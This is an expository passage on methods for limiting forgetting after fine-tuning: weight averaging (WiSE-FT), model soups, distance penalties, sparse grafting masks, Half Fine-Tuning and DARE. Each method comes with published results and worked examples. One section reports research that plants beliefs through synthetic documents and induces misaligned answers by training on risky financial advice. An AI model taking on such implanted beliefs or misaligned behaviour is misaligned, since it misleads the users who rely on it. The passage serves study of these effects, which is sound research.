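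| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost ten points on ImageNet but lowered it on four of the five shifted test sets, including by 12 points on ImageNet-A. The model with averaged weights beat both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on all six test sets.

A quarter of the delta (α = 0.25) was enough for 79% of the gain on ImageNet, and at α = 0.4 the averaged model matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy of 86.2%. ImageNet accuracy peaked at 87.1% for α between 0.6 and 0.7. Mean accuracy on the shifted sets peaked at 77.4% for α = 0.35, so α = 0.5 lies between the two peaks.

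Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern fairly consistent, so they recommend α = 0.5 when nothing better is known. They tested it on two sizes of CLIP, fine-tuning either all the weights or only the output layer, and scored each model by the average of its ImageNet accuracy and its mean accuracy on the shifted sets. By that measure, α = 0.5 came within 0 to 0.4 points of the best α, though the gap reached 2.4 points on individual test sets. The best α was also probably higher for a vision model pretrained on a different collection. For that model they highlight α = 0.8, which added 2.2 points on the shifted sets and lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2.

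Averaging also helped under two distribution shifts where the pretrained CLIP model scored below 30%. With α = 0.5, it improved on the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife photographs from new locations. On seven ordinary classification tasks, it raised accuracy on the new task itself by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

It is not obvious why an average should beat both of the models that went into it. The easiest case to analyse is the one where only the output layer changes. If g(x) is the list of features that the frozen network computes for an image, and W0 and W1 are the old and new output layers, then

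g(x) · [(1 − α)W0 + αW1] = (1 − α) g(x) · W0 + α g(x) · W1

and averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' scores. An average of scores favours whichever model is more confident, meaning the one with the larger gap between its first and second choices. In these experiments, the fine-tuned model was the more confident on ImageNet, and the pretrained model was the more confident on the shifted images. Each model therefore tended to prevail on the kind of image it was better at.

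This argument does not apply exactly to a network in which every layer has changed. Wortsman and colleagues mention an earlier conjecture that points between two solutions lie closer to the centre of a low-loss region, but they leave the question open.

### Averaging several fine-tuned models

WiSE-FT can only produce weights on the line between w0 and one fine-tuned model. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same team, instead averages the weights of many models, each fine-tuned from the same w0 with different settings. Developers usually train many models like this anyway while looking for good settings, then keep the best one and discard the rest.

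A uniform soup averages all the models. A greedy soup starts with the one that scores best on held-out validation data and goes through the others in order of their scores, keeping each one only if adding it to the average does not lower validation accuracy. For comparison, an ensemble runs all the models on every image and averages their scores, so its cost grows with the number of models. These are the results for 72 versions of a small CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet:

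| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup performed nearly as well as the ensemble while needing only the compute to run one model. The gains were smaller for a much larger vision model, where the greedy soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.78% for the best single model.

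Suppose each delta is the sum of a part that all the runs share and a part specific to that run, such as the random drift that Luo and colleagues observed. Averaging k models in a soup leaves the shared part unchanged. If the run-specific parts have equal length and are orthogonal, their average is shorter than each by a factor of √k, so with 16 models it has a quarter of the length. WiSE-FT cannot reduce the run-specific part alone, because it shrinks both parts equally.

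The measurements are consistent with this explanation. For pairs of fine-tuned models, Wortsman and colleagues compared the accuracy of the soup with the mean accuracy of the two models. The soup's advantage was larger when the angle between the two deltas was closer to 90 degrees, and varying the learning rate or the data augmentation produced wider angles. They also mapped the loss over the plane through w0 and two fine-tuned models and found a basin, with none of the three models at the bottom. But when one of a pair had used a high learning rate, the soup did worse than the ensemble, as would happen if there were a ridge between the two models. The greedy recipe guards against this by leaving out any model that lowers the validation score.

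A soup can include w0. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, averaged the pretrained model with three fine-tuned versions: one trained in the ordinary way, one with elastic weight consolidation, and one with a penalty on changes in the model's outputs. For all five vision models of one size, each pretrained on different data, this four-way average kept between 0.2 and 3.7 points more accuracy on other datasets than WiSE-FT at α = 0.5. They did not compare it with WiSE-FT at its best α, so some of the advantage may come from the two penalised models lying closer to w0.

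### Averaging compared with a distance penalty

L2-SP also produces a mixture of old and new weights. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with WiSE-FT using the h/(h + μ) formula from the parabola calculation. L2-SP mixes the weights in a different proportion along each direction, while WiSE-FT uses the same proportion for all of them.

In the four-weight example, with the curvatures used earlier (4, 1, 1 and 0.25) and μ = 2.4, the penalised delta is about (0.25, −0.09, 0.06, 0.01). Its length is 0.27, the same as that of the averaged delta (0.2, −0.15, 0.1, 0.05), but it keeps 80% of the loss reduction, while the averaged delta keeps 75%. At equal distance, averaging can never reach a lower training loss on the new task than the penalty does, because minimising the loss plus a penalty on distance gives the lowest loss available at whatever distance the solution ends up.

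On CLIP, however, averaging did better. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized CLIP model with a range of L2 penalties and also varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. None of these matched the best combinations of ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy that they got by varying α. The only other method that did was a running average of the weights during training. This does not contradict the calculation above, which concerns only the loss on the new task and not, for example, how well the model recognizes sketches.

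Averaging also reduces the need to find the right settings in advance. In these runs, learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift was as much as 8 points lower at the higher rate. A developer who checked only ImageNet would have missed this. Averaging raised the higher-rate run's accuracy under shift.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on models pretrained on large collections of molecules. They fine-tuned the models to predict chemical properties, often from only 50 or 100 labelled examples. Some tasks were classification, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or can pass from the blood into the brain. Others were regression, where the model predicts a number, such as a molecule's solubility.

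When models were pretrained without property labels and fine-tuned on few examples, WiSE-FT stood out on classification and L2-SP on regression. For one such model, Mole-BERT, L2-SP had the lower regression error in 19 of 24 comparisons, which covered four properties, three ways of splitting the data and two sample sizes. WiSE-FT had the lower error in four, each time by less than 0.01, and one was a tie. The largest gap was in predicting solubility from 100 examples with the data split by molecule size, where the error was 1.73 with L2-SP and 2.22 with WiSE-FT.

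With all the training data, the pattern was much weaker. On the splits by size and by chemical structure, WiSE-FT and L2-SP each did better in half of the regression comparisons. WiSE-FT still did better than L2-SP on classification, by 0.6 and 1.1 points on average, but only about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Neither method did especially well on models whose pretraining had used property labels.

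Liu and colleagues explain the split between the two kinds of task by the detail they require. A single chemical group may be enough to identify a toxic molecule, whereas solubility depends on many small effects, which the penalty can respond to during training. The output layer may also contribute to the split. The pretrained models have no output layer for these tasks, so Liu and colleagues average the rest of the network and attach the output layer from the fine-tuned model. That layer then receives different inputs from those it had in training. The classification score depends only on how the molecules rank, so a change of scale that would make numerical predictions badly wrong can leave it unaffected.

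They also tried giving each layer its own mixing coefficient, which they chose by gradient descent on the validation loss. This brought averaging closer to the flexibility of the penalty without retraining the network, and it had lower error than plain WiSE-FT in 20 of the 24 regression comparisons. However, it requires fitting more coefficients, and with 50 training examples there may not be much validation data to fit them on.

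### When half is too much

Hwang and colleagues found a setting in which α = 0.5 fails badly. They fine-tuned a model on one of eight variants of ImageNet, which included sketches, cartoons and artificially corrupted photographs, and measured the change in accuracy on the other seven. They repeated this for each variant and averaged the changes. The table gives results for one size of vision model with four kinds of pretraining. All four models had also been trained on ImageNet before the experiment, so w0 here means the weights after that training.

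| Pretraining data | Fine-tuned (α = 1) | α = 0.5 | Best α tried | Change at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.3 | +3.6 | 0.6 | +4.7 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | −5.5 | +1.7 | 0.3 | +2.3 |
| OpenAI's collection (400 million images) | −38.0 | −18.1 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| LAION-2B (two billion images) | −38.1 | −21.6 | 0.1 | −2.4 |

Hwang and colleagues use α for the share of pretrained weights, so their 0.9 appears here as 0.1, the smallest share of fine-tuned weights they tried. The pretrained model scores zero on this measure by definition, so for the last two models it would have done better than every average in the search. The measure leaves out accuracy on the fine-tuning data, and that accuracy is the reason to use any of w1.

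Averaging along the straight line between w0 and w1 also seems to have been less reliable here than in the CLIP experiments on ImageNet, where the averaged model was always at least as accurate as the corresponding average of the two models' accuracies. The LAION-2B model lost 38.1 points through fine-tuning, so the average of the two accuracies would be a loss of about 19 points, but the averaged model lost 21.6. OpenAI's ResNet-50, a different kind of network, lost 24.1 points through fine-tuning and 29.1 at α = 0.5, so the averaged model was worse than both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.

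Most of the collapse came from the way Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned their models, although they also found that models pretrained on more data lose more. Wortsman and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP models too, including one of the same size, and α = 0.5 worked well for them. They fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, using AdamW with a low learning rate. Hwang and colleagues used much smaller datasets, such as the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, and plain gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.001. When they switched to AdamW at 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points in ordinary fine-tuning instead of 38.1, and it still fitted the new data almost perfectly. The two models with the largest pretraining collections remained the worst affected. A fixed α can't adjust for these differences in fine-tuning, because it keeps the same share of the weight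 change however much damage that change does.

In a more recent experiment on birds, fine-tuning left less damage to repair. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model to name 200 bird species, then tested it on 348 bird classes from another dataset that were not among the 200.

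| α | Accuracy on the 200 trained species | Accuracy on the 348 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other birds by 11.4 points. Averaging at α = 0.5 recovered 10.7 of them and slightly improved accuracy on the trained species. Onda and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on descriptions of the birds as well as their names. It lost 7.0 points, and averaging recovered 6.0 of them. Each result comes from a single training run of the same pretrained model, so the results are better evidence that this kind of loss can be reversed than that 0.5 is the right value of α.

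Accuracy on the trained species barely changes between α = 0.5 and α = 1, while accuracy on the other birds falls by more than ten points. The new task's scores alone therefore give almost no basis for choosing α. Choosing it also requires at least a small test of whatever the model is supposed to keep, such as recognising other birds or, in a chat model, refusing harmful requests.

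## Copying a few fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model (grafting)

Averaging keeps the same share of every weight's change. Grafting keeps the whole change for a few weights and none of it for the rest. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, defined it with a mask γ, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The grafted weights are

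w0 + γ ⊙ (w1 − w0)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A weight takes its fine-tuned value where the mask is 1 and keeps its pretrained value where the mask is 0.

The mask (1, 0, 0, 0) turns the four-weight delta (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.4, 0, 0, 0) and reduces its L2 length from 0.55 to 0.4. With the curvatures used earlier (4, 1, 1 and 0.25), the remaining entry provides 83% of the loss reduction. The distance penalty with μ = 1 kept 92% at a length of 0.37. Grafting therefore keeps less of the loss reduction at a greater distance, but it changes only one weight instead of four.

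Panigrahi and colleagues looked for the weights that hold a newly learned skill. This matters for forgetting too, because if a few thousand weights are enough for the new task, a developer can leave all the others at w0. Model Tailor, a later method for models that handle images and text, also copies a small share of the fine-tuned weights, then adjusts them to make up for the ones it leaves out.

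### Learning the mask

A model with d weights has 2^d possible masks, too many to try them all. Gradient descent cannot search them directly because it makes small adjustments, and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. Panigrahi and colleagues instead give each weight an adjustable number S and pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), whose value always lies between 0 and 1.

They start from a base mask that selects the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning. The working mask is

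γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

This gives 1 − σ(S) for a weight in the base mask and σ(S) for any other weight, so σ(S) measures how far the search has reversed the initial choice for each weight. At the start, σ(S) is close to 0 for every weight. The training program then runs the grafted model on examples of the new task and adjusts S to lower the loss, while w0 and w1 stay fixed.

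For a weight outside the base mask, the chain rule gives the gradient

∂L/∂S = g × (w1 − w0) × σ(S)(1 − σ(S))

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight itself. If g and the weight's movement have opposite signs, copying the fine-tuned value should lower the loss, and the step raises the mask entry. The movement and the sigmoid factor are both tiny, which is probably why the learning rate had to be ten million. The search lasts only 100 steps, so most entries have no time to switch and the mask stays sparse. In the main experiments, the base mask held 0.001% of the weights and the final mask at most 0.01%, or fewer than 8,500.

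*Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the procedure. It drops the base mask, sets γ = σ(S), and adds a multiple of the sum of the mask's entries to the loss to penalize keeping weights. At the end, it rounds every entry to 0 or 1. On twelve language tasks, masks that kept 1% of the fine-tuned weights recovered about 99% of fine-tuned performance.

### Accuracy and calibration

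Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, on 13 classification tasks. The tasks involve either judging a single sentence, such as whether a film review is positive, or comparing two, such as whether they mean the same thing. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on all 12 tasks that had results. With 64 examples per class, it kept 93–94% on three of the 13 tasks and at least 95% on the other ten.

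| Tasks, 4,096 examples per class | Score, fine-tuned | Score, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two-sentence | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

The 95% figure slightly overstates how much the graft recovers, because the pretrained model already scores above zero. Grafting a random 0.01% of the weights changes the model very little, so the resulting score is a fair estimate of the pretrained model's. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the random graft scored 51.6, the learned graft 76.3 and the fine-tuned model 79.6, so the learned graft recovered 88% of the gain. It recovered 91% on QNLI, which tests whether a passage answers a question, and all of the gain on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

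A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. To measure calibration error, Panigrahi and colleagues sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

Σ (n_m / n) × |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

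Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 70% and 60% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

The fine-tuned models were overconfident. On QNLI, the model fitted its training data perfectly but got only 88% of the test questions right, and it was highly confident in most of its answers, including wrong ones. A graft of about 5,000 weights cannot fit the training data perfectly, and its training and test accuracy differed by only about one point. Closeness to w0 alone does not explain the graft's better calibration. The random graft on QNLI is at least as close to w0, yet its calibration error was 34.5, compared with 10.2 for the fine-tuned model and 1.0 for the learned graft.

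### Unfamiliar text and sequences of tasks

The grafted models also performed better on text unlike their training data. Panigrahi and colleagues trained one pair of models to classify the sentiment of phrases from news articles (MPQA) and tested them on reviews. They trained another pair on QNLI and tested them on judging whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it (MNLI and SNLI).

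| Trained on | Tested on | Fine-tuned | Grafted, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | MPQA | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| MPQA | Yelp reviews | 74.2 | 83.7 |
| MPQA | SST-2 film reviews | 77.6 | 84.6 |
| QNLI | QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 |
| QNLI | MNLI | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| QNLI | SNLI | 62.1 | 80.1 |

On the four unfamiliar tests, the grafted models averaged 80.1, the fine-tuned models 69.9, and the best low-rank adapter 74.1. Grafting gave little or no advantage when the new text was similar to the training text, for example when the two were different sets of film reviews.

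The improvement depends on how the weights are trained as well as which ones change. Panigrahi and colleagues also trained only the weights in the QNLI mask, starting from w0. This raised QNLI accuracy from 84.7 to 87.4 but lowered SNLI accuracy from 80.1 to 66.4. Training those weights alone probably made them fit quirks of the QNLI data that full fine-tuning had spread over other weights.

Neither grafting nor WiSE-FT, which averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, was better overall. On one pair of training and test sets, the best graft scored 84.2 on the training task and 80.0 on the unfamiliar task, while the best weight average scored 80.5 and 79.6. On another pair, averaging did better.

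These tests measure robustness but not whether a graft preserves the pretrained model's abilities. He and colleagues provide some evidence on that. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, learned a 1% mask for each, and copied all the selected changes into one model, averaging them where masks overlapped. The masks overlapped so little that the combined model differed from w0 in about 7% of its weights. It kept more of CLIP's original ImageNet accuracy than models merged by the other methods they tried, but its accuracy on the eight new tasks averaged 79.9%, compared with 90.5% for eight separate fine-tuned models.

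Panigrahi and colleagues used masks differently to train a model on three tasks in sequence. They first found a mask for each task. Then, for each new task, they trained only the weights in its mask that were not in any earlier task's mask.

| Method | QNLI (first) | AG News (second) | SST-2 (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| One model, ordinary fine-tuning | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
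| Masks | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

The masks prevent forgetting because, to answer a QNLI question, the program resets every weight outside the QNLI mask to its pretrained value, which undoes all the later training. The method is therefore a compact way to store three single-task models, and someone has to tell the program which task each question belongs to.

### Why the largest changes make a poor mask

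The simplest mask keeps the weights that changed most during fine-tuning and needs no data. He et al. found that it had to include 5–10% of the weights to work, compared with about 1% for a learned mask. At the sparsity used in the RoBERTa experiments, it did much worse than the learned mask, although Panigrahi et al. found that the two masks included many of the same weights.

The distance a weight moves doesn't reliably indicate how much it contributes, because the effect of a change also depends on how sensitive the loss is to that weight. In the four-weight example, the largest change happened to be in the weight with the highest curvature. If the curvatures were 0.25, 1, 1 and 4 instead, the largest change would provide only 19% of the loss reduction and the change of −0.3 would provide 43%. A large mask includes most of the useful changes anyway, but a small mask that selects the largest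 changes can leave out more useful ones.

The parabola example also treats the weights as independent. In a network, one layer's new values may be useful only together with another layer's, and ranking by size misses such combinations. The learned mask accounts for them because the search measures the loss of the grafted model, with pretrained values everywhere outside the mask.

Sensitivity alone is not a good guide to which weights to graft either. Panigrahi and colleagues tried a mask of the weights with the highest Fisher information in the pretrained model, the measure of sensitivity that elastic weight consolidation uses. Grafting 0.01% of the weights with this mask gave a score of 65.1 on QNLI, compared with 84.7 for the learned mask and 50.7 for a random one. The Fisher and learned masks shared fewer than about 10% of their combined weights.

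### The failure under AdamW

The RoBERTa results come from models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW on SST-2 or QNLI, they found no sparse graft that worked well. This is a serious limitation because AdamW is the usual optimiser for language models.

A likely cause is the difference in how far each optimiser moves different weights. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second. Adam moves both about equally far, because its steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. Adam's delta therefore has many entries of similar size, and the new skill may depend on thousands of small changes acting together, which no small mask can capture.

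Adding an L1 penalty on movement to the fine-tuning loss, 0.001 × ‖w − w0‖₁, made sparse grafts possible again. Because the pull of an L1 penalty does not weaken at small distances, a weight stays near w0 unless the task pushes it consistently with a gradient above 0.001. This removes the many small movements that Adam would otherwise make. Li and colleagues got poor accuracy from the same kind of penalty on image classifiers, but its job here is to make the finished delta easy to prune. (Some later comparisons use "grafting" as a name for the L1 penalty itself.)

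AdamW does not always prevent grafting, however. When Panigrahi and colleagues used it to train one model on eight tasks at once, they found small, task-specific masks without any L1 penalty. They suggest that training on several tasks encourages a model to keep the skills separate. Someone who downloads a model fine-tuned on a single task can't safely assume that a very sparse graft exists.

### Keeping or training a random half

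A large enough mask may not need to be learned. Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HFT*, reset half of the weights in the main layers of Llama 2-Chat-7B, Meta's chat model, to those of Llama 2-7B, the pretrained model behind it. They chose whole matrices at random. In each layer, they reset two of the four attention matrices, which control how information passes between tokens. Of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer, which process each token separately, they reset two in half of the layers and one in the other half.

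The pretrained model averaged 22.9 on three tests of factual knowledge, the chat model 5.7 and the half-reset model 13.7. On six tests of abilities such as reasoning and coding, they averaged 34.4, 37.6 and 36.2, in the same order. Resetting half the weights restored nearly half of the lost knowledge score and kept over half of the gain in abilities. As in the RTE run, some of the drop in the knowledge score may reflect the style of the answers, since the knowledge tests require an exact match with the reference answer.

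Half Fine-Tuning applies the same idea during training. It freezes a random half of the matrices at w0 and trains the rest, which also cuts training time by about 30%. Hui and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B on a large collection of instructions and answers.

| Model | Six ability tests | Three knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| All weights trained | 41.0 | 14.7 |
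| All weights trained, then half reset | 40.4 | 16.0 |
| Half the weights trained | 42.9 | 18.1 |
| Low-rank adapter | 38.0 | 22.2 |

Training half the weights avoided about two fifths of the knowledge loss and gave the highest score on the ability tests. The adapter lost much less knowledge but learned less. Lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect as freezing weights. When Hui and colleagues halved the rate in ordinary fine-tuning, the knowledge score fell to 13.7. They did not compare their method with a distance penalty or with an average of w0 and w1, so it is unclear whether changing a random half of the weights is better than halving the delta.

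In a sequence of eight tasks, Half Fine-Tuning used a new random half of the weights for each task. The average score after the last task was 51.3, compared with 45.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, and scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 5.6 points instead of 10.2. Ordinary fine-tuning with some old data replayed scored higher, at 54.3, and adding Half Fine-Tuning to replay made almost no difference for this model.

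Which half of the weights was chosen hardly mattered, as long as it was spread evenly. Five random draws gave averages between 34.4 and 34.6 on the nine tests. But on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, always freezing the same two kinds of attention matrix gave an average of 50 or 51, below both Half Fine-Tuning (55.0) and ordinary fine-tuning (52.4).

Grafting a random half of the weights can work even though RoBERTa needs a learned mask to graft 0.01%, because half is 5,000 times as many. Fine-tuning changes far more weights than the new task requires, so a random half of the changes usually includes enough of them. DARE relies on the same redundancy when it deletes most of the weight changes at random and enlarges the rest. In the RoBERTa experiments, a random 1% was too few and scored 50.7 on QNLI, no better than guessing.

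Training the weights after selecting them makes an even larger difference. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, chose a random mask before training and updated only the weights in it. With 1,000 training examples per task, training 0.01% of the weights of OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, gave an average score of 70.3 on 11 tasks, compared with 70.2 for training all the weights. But with over 27,000 training examples of MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, the random mask scored 74.5 and full training 81.2.

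So a learned mask mainly describes one finished model. It identifies the few weight changes that work without the others, but many other sets of weights could have learned the same task if trained alone.

A model can end up far from w0 even when only a few of its weights change. Xu and Zhang found that sparser masks needed much higher learning rates, up to 0.1, and that the trained weights ended up further from w0 in L2 distance. The few trainable weights had to move a long way to make up for the frozen ones. Xu and Zhang did not test for forgetting, so we can't tell from their results whether a large change to a few weights harms old skills more or less than a smaller change spread over all of them.

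### Other methods called grafting

Two later methods use the name "grafting" for different operations. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) switches between pretrained and fine-tuned weights from one token to the next as the model reads a sentence, to find out where the model retrieves a newly learned fact. It doesn't produce a single set of weights that could replace w1.

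Researchers fine-tuned four language models on invented facts, such as which actors starred together in a made-up film. They then gave each model a sentence that named one actor and stopped just before the other's name. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and on the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except in those two places recovered almost none of it. In some models, one of the two places was enough. Most of the facts were artificial, but a similar but weaker pattern appeared when one model learned from Wikipedia articles about recent films.

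In Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, grafting means training a delta on a base model, before its developer has turned it into a chat model, and then adding the delta to the finished chat model:

w_chat + Δ, where Δ is the change learned on w_base

The method uses no mask and adds every entry of Δ to the chat model. To give the model beliefs or behaviours that researchers want to study, it trains on synthetic documents that describe them. Training the chat model directly on such documents has the side effect of making it treat unrelated made-up things as real.

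Nutter and colleagues measured this side effect by taking the probability a model gives to real things being real and subtracting the probability it gives to made-up things being real. For the chat model Qwen3-14B, the difference was 87 points before training, 31 after direct training and 70 after grafting. Both methods installed the intended beliefs about equally well, but grafting sometimes produced the intended behaviour less strongly. On Llama-3.3-70B, the behaviour score was 42.5 with grafting and 74.6 with direct training.

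They also tried the method on conversations containing risky financial advice. Direct training on these made Qwen3-14B give misaligned answers to 17% of unrelated questions. The delta from the base model was slightly larger by their measure, but the chat model gave no misaligned answers when they added this delta to it. Multiplying the delta by 2.5 raised the rate to 12%. A delta's effect therefore depends on the weights it is added to as well as on its size.

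## Dropping most of the weight change and rescaling the rest (DARE)

Resetting a random half of a chat model's weight matrices to their pretrained values still kept over half of the gain from fine-tuning. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) goes further with DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), which often discards nine tenths of the weight change and enlarges the remaining tenth to make up for the loss.

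DARE sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p, the drop rate. It multiplies the surviving entries by the rescaling factor 1/(1 − p) and adds the result to the pretrained weights:

w0 + γ ⊙ (w1 − w0)/(1 − p)

Each entry of the mask γ is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. DARE's formula is the grafting formula with a random mask and an extra division by 1 − p.

With p = 0.5 the rescaling factor is 2. If DARE keeps the first and third entries of the four-weight delta (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the new delta is (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0).

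### Why the average output stays the same

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. One output of a fine-tuned linear layer is

h = Σ (w0ⱼ + δⱼ)xⱼ

where x is the list of inputs and δ the delta. After DARE, entry j of the delta is δⱼ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero with probability p, so its average value is

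(1 − p) × δⱼ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = δⱼ

The average of h is therefore unchanged for any input. Yu and colleagues call this a rough proof of why DARE works.

The average is over all possible masks, but a developer draws one mask and keeps it. (Dropout, an older training technique, also drops and rescales at random, but it draws a new mask at every step and uses the whole network after training.) A single mask can still be good enough if many entries contribute to each output. Suppose 10,000 entries each add 0.0001 to an output, for a total of 1. With p = 0.9, about 1,000 survive, give or take 30, and each now adds 0.001, so the total is 1, give or take 0.03.

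If the 10,000 contributions had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel and leave a total of around 0.01. The error would still be about 0.03, larger than the change DARE is meant to preserve. So DARE depends on many small weight changes pushing an output in the same direction. The argument also covers only one layer with fixed inputs, whereas in a real network each layer passes its errors on to the next. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) shows that these errors grow with the drop rate and the size of the individual contributions, which is why DARE can fail when the weight changes are large.

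### Fewer changed weights, but a longer delta

DARE leaves the average of each entry alone but not the average of its square, which becomes

(1 − p) × [δⱼ/(1 − p)]² = δⱼ²/(1 − p)

Summed over all the entries, the expected squared length of the delta rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p). In the four-weight example, the original squared length was 0.30. It becomes 0.80 if entries one and three survive and 0.40 if entries two and four do. The average is 0.60, twice the original.

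| Edit | Delta | Weights changed | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 4 | 0.55 |
| Averaging with α = 0.5 | (0.2, −0.15, 0.1, 0.05) | 4 | 0.27 |
| Dropping two entries | (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0) | 2 | 0.45 |
| DARE with the same mask | (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.89 |

The delta's L2 length increases to about 3.2 times its original value at p = 0.9 and ten times at p = 0.99. For a model with eight billion weights and typical delta entries of 0.0001, the length would rise from about 9 to 28 or 89. The L1 length stays the same on average, because rescaling the remaining entries makes up for the dropped ones.

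By the same calculation, the error that DARE adds to w1 has an expected squared length of p/(1 − p) times that of the delta. At p = 0.9, the edited model, which is meant to behave like w1, is about three times as far from w1 as w0 is. Its distance from w0 is slightly larger.

DARE moves the model further from its pretrained weights in L2 distance, even though it makes the delta sparse. The expectation argument also holds for inputs from old tasks, so DARE should on average reproduce any forgetting in w1. If entries are dropped without rescaling, the average delta is 1 − p times the original, the same as when averaging w0 and w1 with α = 1 − p, so the model does return part of the way to its pretrained behaviour.

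### How much of the delta can go

Yu and colleagues tested DARE on public models that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code. These models had 7 to 70 billion weights and came from the Llama, Llama 2 and Code Llama families. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned two much smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, on eight language tasks.

Many of these models kept nearly all of their target performance at a drop rate of 0.9. At 0.99, the 70-billion-weight version of the mathematics model WizardMath still did well on the school mathematics test GSM8K, but the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate higher drop rates.

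One exception is WizardLM-70B, which is fine-tuned to follow instructions. At a drop rate of 0.9, its score fell sharply on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The DARE paper suggests that following instructions draws on more of the delta, and that the delta's entries depend more on one another. If so, the tolerable drop rate depends on the skill as well as the model's size, and a developer has to test each case.

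Yu and colleagues also applied DARE to the fine-tuned weights themselves, so a dropped weight became zero instead of returning to its pretrained value. At a drop rate of only 0.1, the GSM8K score of WizardMath-13B fell from 64.2 to 0.4. They take this as confirmation that fine-tuning unlocks abilities the pretrained model already has, rather than adding new ones.

The difference in error size may be enough to explain the collapse. If delta entries are about 1% as large as the weights, DARE at p = 0.9 adds an error with a norm about 3% that of the full weights. Dropping a tenth of the full weights and rescaling the rest adds an error of 33%. So the experiment shows that a delta tolerates much more pruning than the full weights do, but it is weak evidence about where the model's knowledge came from.

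### Why the survivors need rescaling

Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of rescaling by comparing DARE with a version that only drops entries. For every token, they measured the cosine similarity between each layer's internal signals and those of the fine-tuned model, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. With rescaling, the similarity was above 0.95 at p = 0.9, both for WizardMath-7B on GSM8K and for BERT on a test of grammatical acceptability. Without rescaling, the similarity for WizardMath-7B fell to about 0.85 at p = 0.5 and 0.68 at p = 0.9, and performance on the target task dropped noticeably once 30% or 40% of the entries were gone.

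A similarity of 0.68 is too low if the aim is to reproduce w1, but someone trying to undo forgetting might want this shift back towards the model's pretrained behaviour.

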